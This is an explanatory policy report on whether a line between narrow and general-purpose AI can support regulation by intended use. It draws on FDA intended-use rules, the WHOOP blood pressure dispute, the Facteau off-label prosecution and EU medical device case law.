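# Can generality be defined precisely enough to regulate AI by intended use?

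## What is a line between narrow and general AI supposed to do?

Regulation by intended use means deciding which rules apply to a product based on the purpose its maker offers it for. For example, US law treats an article as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. EU and UK medical law use the term "intended purpose" for much the same idea. This method only works if a product has a purpose someone can state. Many AI systems have one, such as reading X-rays or transcribing speech, but the large models behind chatbots do not. Lawmakers who want to regulate AI by its use therefore need a way to tell the two kinds apart.

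The same phone app can be regulated differently depending on what the company sells it for. If an app that reads its owner's movement and pulse is sold as a step counter for people who want to keep fit, it is a wellness product, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, leaves it alone. If the company sells the same code as a heart monitor that detects rhythm disorders, the app is a medical device. The company must then register it, usually notify FDA before selling it, follow rules on manufacturing and labelling, and report malfunctions. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), its guidance on low-risk health products, gives a similar example of a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to show "activity and recovery". It qualifies as a wellness product if the company has validated the blood pressure values, but it stops qualifying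 if a claim about any of its functions implies medical use. Regulators consider what a product does as well as how it is advertised.

A regulator who knows a system's stated purpose also knows what to test. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for AI built for one task. Evaluators hold back some data with known answers, run the system on it and count the errors. They know what the system is for, they can define the range of inputs it will receive, and another team can repeat the measurement. None of this carries over easily to a model that drafts letters, writes code and interprets blood tests. Evaluators can measure its "reasoning" or "language understanding" on a benchmark, but the scores are often only weakly related to how well it performs a particular real job.

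Narrow and general systems also differ in the harms they can cause. Wang and colleagues point out that software for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening raises similar worries about fairness and transparency, because all of it helps someone make decisions about people. A general model can do that work too, but it can also write children's stories with unsuitable content, draft legal documents that cite invented cases and produce code with security holes. A regulator therefore can't choose one set of rules based on what the model is for.

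A maker's statement of what its system is for does not settle much either. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, and announced a separate space for those conversations. The service can explain lab results and draw on a user's medical records, yet OpenAI described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*, OpenAI found during testing that more than 70% of health conversations still took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, so it built the feature into ordinary chats.

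### Narrow, general, capable, autonomous

A narrow system performs one task or a small, fixed set of related tasks, while a general system performs many different tasks competently. The difference usually starts in training. Developers of a narrow system start with the task and train the system to reproduce the right answers in labeled examples, such as old loan applications marked "repaid" or "defaulted". Developers of a general model mostly use self-supervision, in which the training material supplies its own answers. For example, they hide words in a text and the model learns to fill them in. In doing so, the model builds an internal representation of language that lets it write letters or program, although nobody chose those tasks as the goal. Wang and colleagues still count the model as general after someone tunes it for a single prediction task, because it keeps that representation.

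El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, instead count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By that measure, a recommendation engine with trillions of parameters is specialised if it offers only recommendations. Wang and colleagues would call a large language model general even if users could access only one function, whereas El-Mhamdi and colleagues would call it specialised.

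Much of this disagreement goes away once one separates the model from the system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it, including its interface, instructions and safeguards. In UpDoc, for example, a diabetes app that FDA has cleared for sale, a language model handles the conversation with the patient while a fixed algorithm sets the insulin dose, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The system is narrow whether or not the model inside it is general. A statute that doesn't specify whether it classifies models or systems will therefore give two answers for the same product.

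Generality is also distinct from capability, which is how well a system does any one thing. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) gives the example of a rudimentary autocomplete program. In theory the program could finish any text, even a complex report, which gives it breadth of a sort, but it would do so badly.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has the opposite profile, since it forecasts hurricanes very well but cannot write a letter. Comparing forecasts for the 2026 season, Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported that it was predicting storm tracks better than every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, and better than the US National Hurricane Center's own forecasts. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*,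 recounts that when Hurricane Isaias formed that autumn, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin.

Autonomy is a further property, which people often confuse with generality. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) uses European data protection authorities' definition of automated decision-making, "the ability to make decisions by technological means without human involvement". Schuett compares two virtual assistants, one that reminds its owner of friends' birthdays and one that can buy things. The second needs more regulation because of what it may do without being asked, and the number of subjects it can discuss hardly matters. Autonomy doesn't require generality, since a self-driving car acts on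 its own within a single task. A chatbot that only answers questions may also cover every subject without making any decisions.

It follows that a system can be narrow and dangerous. Facial recognition is one task, and Schuett notes that studies have found racial and gender bias in it and that San Francisco and Boston have banned its use by law enforcement. UpDoc serves adults with one disease, on prescription. Even so, in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the agency's published account of the clearance, reviewers placed the software at a "major" level of concern because a wrong insulin instruction can injure someone. A system can equally be general and weak. A small language model trained on a modest budget will attempt a sonnet, a contract or a diagnosis and do all of them poorly. (That does not make it harmless, since somebody may believe the diagnosis.)

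So breadth is a bad proxy for danger, and a law that used it as one would target the wrong systems. The better reason to draw the line is to mark where regulation by intended use stops working. A regulator can start from what a narrow product is for, but needs another starting point for a general one.

### Three jobs for the line

Lawmakers can use a line between narrow and general AI for three purposes, and a definition good enough for one may be useless for another.

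The most demanding job is to decide whether a law applies at all, which lawyers call its material scope. A line that does this must make few errors in either direction. If a statute covers only general-purpose models, a developer whose model falls outside the definition has no obligations under it, and even a dangerous model goes unregulated unless another law covers it. The opposite error imposes the whole statute on someone who had no reason to expect it. Uuk and colleagues saw that risk in the definition that EU governments proposed in 2022, which listed functions such as image recognition and "pattern detection". They thought it broad enough to include linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Developers also gain most from staying just under a threshold when it determines scope.

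A second job is to determine which duties apply to a system that the law already covers. A mistake here puts a system under the wrong set of duties, which matters more the more the two sets differ. The law can tolerate a fair number of doubtful cases if the sets largely overlap, but not if each set presupposes a particular kind of system. Wang and colleagues found American bills whose duties did not fit the systems they defined. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, had a definition of AI broad enough to include systems that generate content, yet it required disclosure of the datasets' owners and of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement is sensible for a credit-scoring model with forty input columns but makes little sense for a model trained on a large part of the internet. A New York bill had the reverse fault. It defined AI in terms of predictions and decisions, but some of its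 provisions dealt with the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), which is a concern about generative models.

It also matters which category faces stricter rules. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the EU's AI Act restricts some specialised models more heavily than models claimed to have general ability, which they liken to giving a family doctor more freedom to operate on an eye than an ophthalmologist. Where they are right, developers have a motive to describe narrow products as general.

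The third job is to exempt harmless tools. Wrongly refusing an exemption means some paperwork for a harmless product's maker, whereas wrongly granting one to a risky product may do a user much more harm. A careful legislator therefore draws an exemption tightly and leaves doubtful cases inside the law. FDA's wellness policy does this by requiring a product to have a wellness purpose and also present a low risk. A laser sold only to rejuvenate the skin has a wellness purpose, but FDA does not exempt it because it can burn skin and eyes. An exemption for "narrow AI" with no low-risk condition would cover facial recognition and insulin software along with spell-checkers.

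### What makes a legal definition good enough

Schuett used EU and US law and accepted legislative practice to derive six requirements for a good definition of AI. Most people who argue over how to define AI skip this step and assume that everyone knows what a good definition would look like.

| Requirement | What the definition must do | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Few wrongful inclusions | Leave out cases that the law's aim gives no reason to regulate | Proportionality |
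| Few wrongful exclusions | Cover the cases that the law's aim does give reason to regulate | Effectiveness |
| Precision | Make it possible to determine clearly whether a case falls under it | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine |
| Understandability | Follow ordinary usage, so that non-experts can in principle apply it | Legal certainty; the US vagueness doctrine |
| Practicability | Allow a decision with little effort, from information people usually have | Good legislative practice |
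| Flexibility | Survive technical progress without constant amendment | Good legislative practice |

Precision is a legal requirement as well as good drafting. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The EU principle of legal certainty similarly requires that people can find out what their obligations are. Uuk and colleagues cite a survey that suggests the EU's draft definition of a general-purpose system fell well short of this. In the survey, 13% of European start-ups were unsure whether the definition covered their products. Another 45% were sure that it did, which is arguably more worrying, because the draft contained no clear criteria for deciding this.

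Schuett tested existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" against the six requirements and found them much too broad and too vague. Schuett proposes instead to define the sources of risk directly: how developers built a system, what people use it for and what it can do. Schuett also doubted that any definition of generality could meet the requirements, mainly because it would be too vague. That doubt was about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and it came before EU law had a category for general-purpose models, so it does not settle whether that more modest category can work. But the same worry applies, because breadth comes in degrees and a court has to decide whether a given model is in the category or not.

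One could reply that courts regularly interpret vague words. Schuett argues that vagueness is a matter of degree, and that leaving a hard definition to judges changes who must solve the problem without making it easier. That seems right but incomplete, because judges have the advantage over legislators of deciding with a real case in front of them.

The requirements also conflict. A threshold in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is precise and fairly easy to check. Wang and colleagues object that such technical properties are poor proxies for harm, so a precise law may include or exclude the wrong systems. Broad wording lasts longer but tells people less about what the law covers. Even a line that regulators have worked with for years can move. The FDA warned the wearables company WHOOP about a blood pressure feature in July 2025, then stepped back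 from that position six months later, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*.

### Eight test systems

Problems with a definition of generality tend to appear only when someone applies it to a product. This report therefore tests definitions on eight systems, chosen to include both easy and awkward cases.

- GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading assistant, is a closed model: customers can use it but cannot obtain its weights.
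- Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is comparably broad, but anyone can download its weights and modify it.
- A small language model, trained with little compute, attempts the same range of tasks as the large ones and does most of them worse.
- A speech transcription model turns recordings into text, on any subject a speaker may choose.
- Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext, forecasts the weather, tropical cyclones included, and does no other kind of work; in Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the company announced that it was making the model open source.
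- A protein or genome model learns from biological sequences and can serve many purposes within one science.
- ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI opened to US users in July 2026 with OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), is a general assistant with a health feature and a disclaimer.
- UpDoc's diabetes software, which FDA cleared in December 2025, is by the company's account, as the law firm McGuireWoods reports, the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a large language model.

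## How does medical law decide what a product is intended for?

US law infers a product's intended use from evidence. The company's statements about the product count, but a disclaimer alone won't keep the product out of medical law. *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), the government's online text of the rule for devices (21 CFR 801.4), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling, or of their representatives. A parallel section applies to drugs. Establishing objective intent doesn't require proof of what the company's managers privately thought. Judges have told juries to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information.

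### Claims, design and circumstances

The regulation first lists the company's own expressions, such as labelling claims, advertising, and oral or written statements. For some products, these alone are enough to establish intended use. *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021), the Federal Register document in which FDA issued the current text, discusses the example of honey. A court held in 1963 that honey was a drug solely because its seller claimed it cured various diseases, even though honey has no such effect on the body.

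A seller of something that does affect the body can't avoid drug regulation just by making no claims about it. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana labelled as incense and "not for human consumption". The defendants knew that customers bought it as a drug, and a jury convicted them of distributing misbranded drugs.

A product's design or composition can also be evidence of its intended use. If a company sells a stent (a small tube that holds a passage in the body open) for one purpose but sizes it for another, FDA can use the size as evidence of the real purpose. Some commenters worried that this would discourage products with several possible uses. FDA replied that, for example, its reviewers do not always examine a software function that a developer has built in but locked, though the company must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. This example depends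 on the developer being able to identify the function and switch it off.

FDA can also look at how a product reaches its users. In a 2001 case about balloons of nitrous oxide on sale in a rock concert parking lot, a federal court observed that the alleged sellers needed no label, since buyers could tell from the setting what the gas was for. In a 1992 case over surgical gloves, the manufacturer denied any medical purpose. Its only customer, the US government, bought the gloves solely for medical use, and the court found them to be medical devices.

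FDA considers such a wide range of evidence because sellers would otherwise omit the claim and keep selling the product. One man sold dextromethorphan, an ingredient of cough medicines, for recreational use, and five customers died in the four months his company operated. Dextromethorphan was not a controlled substance, so prosecutors could not use the narcotics laws, but they could show that he intended it as a drug.

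The regulation gives no weights for combining this evidence. According to FDA, one piece may be enough in some cases, while others require several together. The law firm Sidley objected that this leaves "relevance" as the only governing principle, and that the 2021 wording made promotional claims less central to the test. FDA denied changing its practice and wrote in the Federal Register that manufacturers had shown "little difficulty" understanding the rules in nearly seventy years. Companies also argued that using their truthful statements as evidence violates free speech, but several courts have rejected this argument, including the trial court in the Facteau prosecution.

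Intended use can change after a product leaves its manufacturer. A distributor who sells it for a different purpose must supply labelling for the new purpose. A company that builds a medical app on another company's language model is in roughly the same position, because it can have a medical purpose even if the model's developer has none.

### Does knowing about a use mean intending it?

Doctors may lawfully use an authorised device for a purpose outside its authorisation, which is called off-label use, and manufacturers often find out. Until 2021, the regulation required a manufacturer who knew of such a use to supply adequate labelling for it. Read literally, this rule made companies answerable for doctors' choices. The lawyer Shapiro (2021) points out in *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* that this was odd, because a company could commit a crime by continuing lawful sales before it had clearance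 for the off-label use.

An industry group petitioned FDA in 2013 to remove the provision, and FDA proposed to do so in 2015. But in January 2017 FDA issued a final rule that kept knowledge as a basis for finding intent and, in Shapiro's view, arguably strengthened that basis. After another petition, FDA postponed the rule and in March 2018 made the delay indefinite. The rule never took effect. FDA made a new proposal in September 2020, which led to the August 2021 rule that replaced the old provision with a proviso.

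Under the proviso, FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its device that way. The proviso applies only to devices already approved, cleared, granted marketing authorisation or exempted from premarket notification.

Because of the word "solely", a firm's knowledge of off-label use can still be one piece of evidence among several. A commenter asked FDA to delete the word for that reason, and FDA refused. Sidley concludes that such knowledge still counts against a firm. Shapiro thinks FDA is unlikely to bring a case based on it unless there was also significant unlawful promotion. FDA did say that knowledge combined with the kinds of communication its guidance permits would not be enough on its own to establish a new intended use.

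The proviso also depends on the product and on who uses it. FDA noted in the Federal Register that its position applies only to products already lawfully on the market for at least one medical use. The proviso also mentions only health care providers. FDA generally avoids interfering with their professional judgement about individual patients, but that reason doesn't apply to someone treating themselves at home.

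Suppose a company sells software with no medical authorisation and learns that thousands of customers use it to manage an illness. The proviso doesn't help the company, because the software is unauthorised and the users are lay people. The general rule applies instead, so FDA may show intent by pointing to circumstances in which people use an article, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose "for which it is neither labeled nor advertised".

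The regulation allows FDA to use such knowledge as evidence but doesn't make it sufficient by itself, and the old duty to relabel is gone. In the cases FDA cites, there was usually other evidence besides consumers' use, such as the known effect of a drug or a suspicious way of selling it. The court in the nitrous oxide case treated consumers' intentions as relevant only insofar as they helped show the seller's. So a company in this position can't be sure which use the law will treat as intended until FDA or a court has weighed the rest of the evidence. The proviso doesn't protect OpenAI, which publishes figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about their health, although Congress has excluded some health software from the definition of a device on other grounds.

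### Europe starts from the manufacturer's documents

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer supplies in the label, the instructions for use, promotional or sales material and statements, and the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical evidence). The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 list only labelling, instructions and promotional material. Neither definition mentions what the manufacturer knows about actual use or includes an open category like the American "circumstances surrounding the distribution".

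In *Brain Products* (case C-219/11, 2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. BioSemi sold a system that records electrical activity in the human body, including the brain. A competitor, Brain Products, tried to stop the sales because the system lacked the CE mark that medical devices must carry. BioSemi replied that it did not sell the system for medical use. Read literally, the directive then in force covered the system, because recording brain signals is a way of investigating a physiological process. The Court mentioned sports equipment that measures how organs are working, and saw no justification for requiring its makers to go through medical certification.

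*Snitem* (case C-329/16, 2017) concerned Philips software that helped hospital doctors prescribe drugs. One function used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The Court held that software with this function is a medical device, even though it does not act in or on the body. Software that only stores or transmits patient data is not a medical device. If a program has several modules, only those with a medical purpose need the CE mark.

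*Snitem* brings the European test closer to the US one than the European definition suggests, because the Court looked at what the function did with a patient's data. But Philips offered that function to doctors for prescribing, so the Court did not have to decide whether to disregard a disclaimer. Judging by the wording of the two tests, a non-medical label should protect a manufacturer better in Europe than in the US, provided the manufacturer's advertising does not contradict it, since the European test also covers advertising.

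### When a specific use is a new use

A company can honestly state its product's purpose so broadly that it covers very different risks. "Cutting soft tissue," for example, could describe a laser that removes a skin growth or one that reshapes the eye. Medical law comes closest to grading generality in FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), which explains how the agency decides whether a specific use falls within a general use for which a device is already on sale.

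The evidence a company needs depends on whether FDA decides that the specific use is part of the general one. If it is, the company can still use premarket notification, known as 510(k), which requires it to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. If the specific use is a new intended use, the company needs premarket approval, which requires it to establish that the device is safe and effective, unless FDA puts the device in a lower risk class.

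FDA ranks proposed uses of a device from general to specific. For a device that treats patients, the levels are a function alone, such as cutting; a type of tissue; an organ or organ system; a particular disease or group of patients; and an effect on the patient's outcome, such as more lasting remissions from cancer. For a diagnostic device, the levels are measuring a quantity, such as heart rate; a population or part of the body; a clinical use, such as screening; and an effect on outcomes, such as fewer deaths from breast cancer.

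FDA considers that ranking together with seven criteria:

| Criterion | What FDA asks about the specific use |
|---|---|
| Risk | Does it bring new risks that the general use does not normally carry? |
| Public health impact | Does it affect public health much more, for example because it reaches different people? |
| Knowledge base | Is there evidence that the medical community already regards it as part of the general use? |
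| Endpoints | How far do the measures that evaluate the general use also work for this one? |
| Tool or treatment | Does the physician perform a task with the device, as with a scalpel, or is the device itself the treatment? |
| Adjunctive therapy | Does it need another product that the general use does not routinely need? |
| Design changes | Do changes that suit the device to this use make it less suitable for the rest of the general use? |

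FDA has treated some specific claims for ultrasound machines as new uses and others as part of a use it had already allowed. It had allowed the machines for evaluating soft tissue. When a company wanted to add that its machine could pick out small structures such as tendons and nerves, FDA considered this a more detailed description of the same use. But it considered helping to tell benign from malignant breast lesions a new use, because a false negative could lead a doctor to postpone a biopsy.

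FDA made a similar distinction for lasers. It accepted wrinkle removal as part of skin resurfacing, since both aim to restore the skin, but it did not accept correcting short sight as part of cutting and coagulating soft tissue. Correcting short sight could damage a patient's vision, millions of people might want it, and, unlike the laser's other uses, its success was measured by how well the patient could see.

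FDA declined to offer a bright line, saying one would stop its reviewers from considering important public health concerns. It also warned against using the criteria as a scale to calculate an answer. Congress had asked for the guidance in 1997 after a Senate committee complained that FDA had not established a consistent pattern. The guidance probably made the reasoning easier to follow, but a company near the boundary still has to ask FDA. FDA agreed with the applicant in the vast majority of cases, though in some only after seeing clinical data.

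Some of these criteria would also apply to a language model. If a developer offered a model for "answering questions" and later offered it for recommending insulin doses, the risks would be new, and a score for general question-answering would not establish that the doses were safe. Under the criteria, this would probably count as a new use, whether or not the model was "general".

The criteria are less useful before a company asks to add a specific claim. FDA applies them by comparing that claim with a general use that it can already evaluate, such as whether a laser cuts. If a developer never names a specific use, FDA has no claim to compare. FDA also applies the criteria to one use at a time, so they provide no way to count uses or decide how many make a product general.

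### The WHOOP case

Measuring a quantity is the least specific thing a diagnostic device can do. FDA and the wearables company WHOOP disagreed over whether a company can sell a blood pressure measurement as something other than medicine. According to SGB Media, the user calibrates WHOOP's feature, Blood Pressure Insights, once with an ordinary cuff, and each morning it estimates blood pressure from heart rate, heart rate variability and patterns of blood flow during sleep. WHOOP trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members.

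FDA met WHOOP twice in May 2025 and sent the company a *Warning Letter* (2025) on 14 July. WHOOP had relied on an exclusion that Congress created in 2016 for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. FDA answered that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension" (abnormally low and high blood pressure), and that WHOOP's blood pressure feature was therefore a medical device.

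FDA then considered the evidence that section 801.4 allows. It cited WHOOP's statement that "Higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep" and the company's promise of "medical-grade" insights on its website. It also cited the product's design, which included a gauge that marked a target range in green, yellow and orange. FDA added that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors as medical devices even though their labels never mentioned diagnosing hypertension.

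WHOOP's labelling stated that the feature was not a medical device and could not diagnose or manage a condition. In FDA's view, this could not outweigh a design whose sole purpose was to produce a blood pressure reading. FDA also had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. The 2021 proviso leaves open this situation, in which the product is unauthorised and the users are lay people. FDA used the evidence to show that the disclaimers did not work, but did not base its finding of intent on this evidence alone. Karow (2026), a medical device consultant, objects in *WHOOP, There It Is* that FDA did not say how many people used the feature this way or how it found out.

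The letter also dealt with risk. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves and go without treatment. So even if WHOOP's purpose had been wellness, FDA would not have treated the feature as low-risk.

Lawyers criticised the "inherently associated" argument within days. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, pointed out that FDA had long classified blood oxygen monitors by their claims, treating a monitor sold for sport or aviation as a wellness product but requiring clearance if the same monitor was sold for hospital use. Blood oxygen and heart rate are as closely associated with disease as blood pressure is, and errors in measuring them can also have serious consequences. Karow added that, on FDA's reasoning, bathroom scales would be medical devices because weight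 is associated with obesity.

The critics seem right about FDA's argument, which would leave very little of the exclusion that Congress created. But WHOOP may still have had a weak case. "Medical-grade" is a claim about clinical quality, and Karow notes that the company sold the feature in its most expensive subscription tier, together with functions that FDA had cleared as medical. FDA could have relied on those facts instead of the nature of blood pressure.

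WHOOP said in August that it would not disable its blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). In September, FDA widened its position with a public notice, *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025). Meanwhile, FDA's parent department was promoting wearables. FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) quotes the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as wanting every American to have a wearable within four years.

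FDA changed its position on 6 January 2026 with wellness guidance that lets a wrist-worn product report validated blood pressure values. The company must intend the output solely for wellness, and the product must not prompt specific clinical action or substitute for an authorised device. FDA says that references to diagnostic thresholds or the phrase "medical grade" disqualify a product.

The new boundary depends on quite fine distinctions in places. At a town hall on the guidance, FDA staff used the example of a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute, which doctors accept as the threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. A wellness product may alert its user at that threshold, but it should not state the number or name the condition. The alert also should not use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal.

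FDA ended the dispute on 17 June 2026 with its *Closeout Letter* (2026). It said it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified", citing WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, and the new guidance. The letter does not list the changes, but Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* that they had satisfied FDA's requirements for wellness products.

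### How predictable was the outcome?

The statutory exclusion and section 801.4 did not change between the two letters, but FDA's guidance and WHOOP's product both did, so it is hard to tell how far FDA reversed itself. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*, reads the 2025 statements as excluding blood pressure products from the wellness policy as a category, and the 2026 guidance as letting them back in. On that reading FDA did reverse itself, but the firm adds that the product FDA objected to in July 2025 might still have failed under the new guidance. On that view WHOOP could have foreseen part of its trouble, since calling an unauthorised product "medical-grade" was always risky.

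A company could not have predicted the outcome from the text of the law. A cautious competitor that read the July letter and withdrew a similar feature would have given up a product that FDA was willing to tolerate six months later. WHOOP kept selling its feature and ended up better off. Its chief executive later wrote, SGB Media reports, that many experts had advised the company that removing the feature was the only way forward.

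The case depended on whether some outputs are medical regardless of what the seller calls them, which the regulation leaves to judgement. If they are, a chatbot that interprets a blood test is a medical device despite any disclaimers, but if only claims matter, the seller can avoid that classification through careful wording. The FDA's 2026 position is between the two, with conditions on wording, design and accuracy, and is more useful to a company than either extreme.

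The guidance is also easier to withdraw than a regulation. It is not binding, and under it FDA only declines to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices. The closeout letter covers one feature of one company's product and does not extend to later modifications. The guidance is more specific about sensors than about chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* counts wellness chatbots among the products whose status had become unclear, and describes the 2026 update as only a partial response.

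## Has enforcement against off-label use held products to their labels?

Enforcement has restrained the companies that sell medical products more than the doctors who use them. In one well-measured case, doctors placed roughly a million bile-duct stents in blood vessels between 2003 and 2006, although the FDA had been limiting its clearances of these stents since 1998 because of that practice. The stents were authorised for use in bile ducts, unlike WHOOP's blood pressure feature, which had no medical authorisation.

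### What doctors may do and companies may not

The US device statute protects a health care practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device on a patient "for any condition or disease". Manufacturers do not have the same freedom, as Lipez (2023) explains in *United States of America v. William Facteau*, writing for the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. To sell a cleared device for a use that is a "major change or modification" of the cleared one, a company must notify FDA at least ninety days beforehand and supply data on how the new use could affect safety and effectiveness. Selling the device for that use without clearance is a crime, even if the device itself is unchanged.

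FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) explains why the agency treats companies and doctors differently. Evidence that a product is safe and effective for one purpose does not guarantee that it will be for another, and punishing a company after the sale comes too late for patients the product has already harmed. The restriction on companies also gives them a reason to run trials, because a company that could get a product authorised for the easiest use and then sell it for all the others would have little reason to study the others. But some patients have a disease with no proven treatment, or have tried everything authorised for it, and their doctors may judge that an off-label use is worth trying.

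Off-label use is routine in medicine. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of American office-based doctors' use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of that off-label use had little or no scientific support. Those figures are old and cover drugs rather than devices, but they suggest that off-label use can remain common even when promoting it is banned.

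Drug companies have paid billions of dollars to settle cases involving off-label promotion. Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion in 2009, partly for promoting its painkiller Bextra for unapproved uses, and GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion in 2012, partly for promoting the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18. Both settlements also covered other allegations, so only part of each total was for off-label promotion.

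### The Facteau case

The Facteau prosecution is a good test of whether a label can protect a company whose product is plainly built for something else. Acclarent made devices for ear, nose and throat surgeons. Its existing balloon devices did not work for inflammation of the ethmoid sinuses, so in January 2006 its officers approved a project to deliver a steroid, Kenalog-40, to those sinuses for fourteen days. The result was Stratus, a small balloon with many tiny pores, attached to a catheter. A surgeon would place the balloon in the sinus and fill it with the steroid, which would seep out over about two weeks. Acclarent matched the size of the pores to the thickness of Kenalog.

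Acclarent decided to seek FDA clearance for Stratus first as a spacer that keeps the sinus open after surgery and moistens it with saline, and to apply for the steroid use later. FDA judges a new device's intended use from the proposed labelling, and it cleared the spacer in September 2006, a month after Acclarent applied.

The following spring, Acclarent asked to change the instructions so that surgeons could fill the balloon with saline or some "other therapeutic agent". FDA refused and said the company would need a new clearance before marketing Stratus for that use. Acclarent then tried to collect clinical evidence, but had to stop one study in December 2007 because FDA found that it posed a significant risk to participants. The company still launched Stratus in 2008. It had to stop a second study in July 2009 after reports of adverse events, and it never completed a study or applied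 for the steroid use.

The design was powerful evidence because Stratus barely worked for its cleared purpose. Saline is much thinner than Kenalog and ran straight out of the pores, and the balloon held too little of it to be of much use. A surgeon on Acclarent's advisory board demonstrated the leak at a conference the company sponsored. He testified that he used saline in about 15% of his Stratus procedures, but the sales representatives who testified knew of no one who used it that way.

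The sales methods also suggested that Acclarent intended Stratus to be used with the steroid. *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues filed in the Supreme Court, lists the government's evidence, including training sessions where surgeons practised with Kenalog or with coffee creamer, which looks like it. At a large surgeons' conference, Acclarent divided its booth in two. Staff on the American side did not discuss off-label uses, but they sent anyone who asked about uses to the international side, where staff explained how to use Stratus with the steroid. Sales representatives also learned "probing questions" that would lead a surgeon to raise the subject first, because FDA treats answers to unsolicited questions more leniently than promotion. Stratus brought in $33.5 million from 2008 to 2011.

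Prosecutors charged William Facteau, the former chief executive, and Patrick Fabian, the former head of sales. After a thirty-day trial in 2016, the jury acquitted them of conspiracy and wire fraud. It convicted them on ten counts of distributing an adulterated or misbranded device, but found that they had not intended to defraud or mislead anyone. That finding made the offences misdemeanours rather than felonies. These misdemeanours are strict-liability crimes, so an executive can be guilty simply for failing to prevent a violation they had the authority to prevent.

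The judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000, and sentenced both to time served. The First Circuit upheld the convictions and fines in December 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 7 October 2024, as Law360's *High Court Denies Petition Filed By Executives Convicted Of Off-Label Marketing* (2024) reported. Prosecutors had shown that a label does not protect executives when a product's real purpose is obvious. But the case ended sixteen years after Stratus went on sale, and both men had left the company long before a grand jury indicted them. Such a slow process may deter other executives, but it came too late to help the patients who received Stratus.

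The defendants also argued that "intended use" is unconstitutionally vague because almost anything can be evidence of it. The court disagreed. A law is vague if people can't tell what fact the prosecution must prove, but not merely because that fact may be hard to prove in a close case. Courts are also more lenient with economic regulation, since businesses can get legal advice and can often ask the agency for its view.

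That distinction is useful for judging definitions of general AI. Acclarent either meant Stratus to deliver a steroid or didn't, even if it takes a lot of evidence to find out. But there may be no answer to whether a model is "general" until the law specifies how many tasks it must perform and how well. A court could more easily forgive a definition that is hard to apply to a borderline model than one that doesn't specify what to measure.

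### Can a company get into trouble for telling the truth?

Facteau and Fabian said they had been punished for truthful speech, which the First Amendment protects. They relied on *United States v. Caronia*, a 2012 decision in which another appeals court, the Second Circuit, overturned the conviction of a drug company's sales representative. The government had used only his statements to prove his guilt, and the trial judge had told jurors that pharmaceutical representatives may not promote off-label uses. The Second Circuit concluded that the government had prosecuted him for the speech itself. In *Amarin v. FDA* (2015), a federal trial court in New York followed *Caronia* and declared that a drug manufacturer had a right to promote an off-label use of its product with truthful, non-misleading statements.

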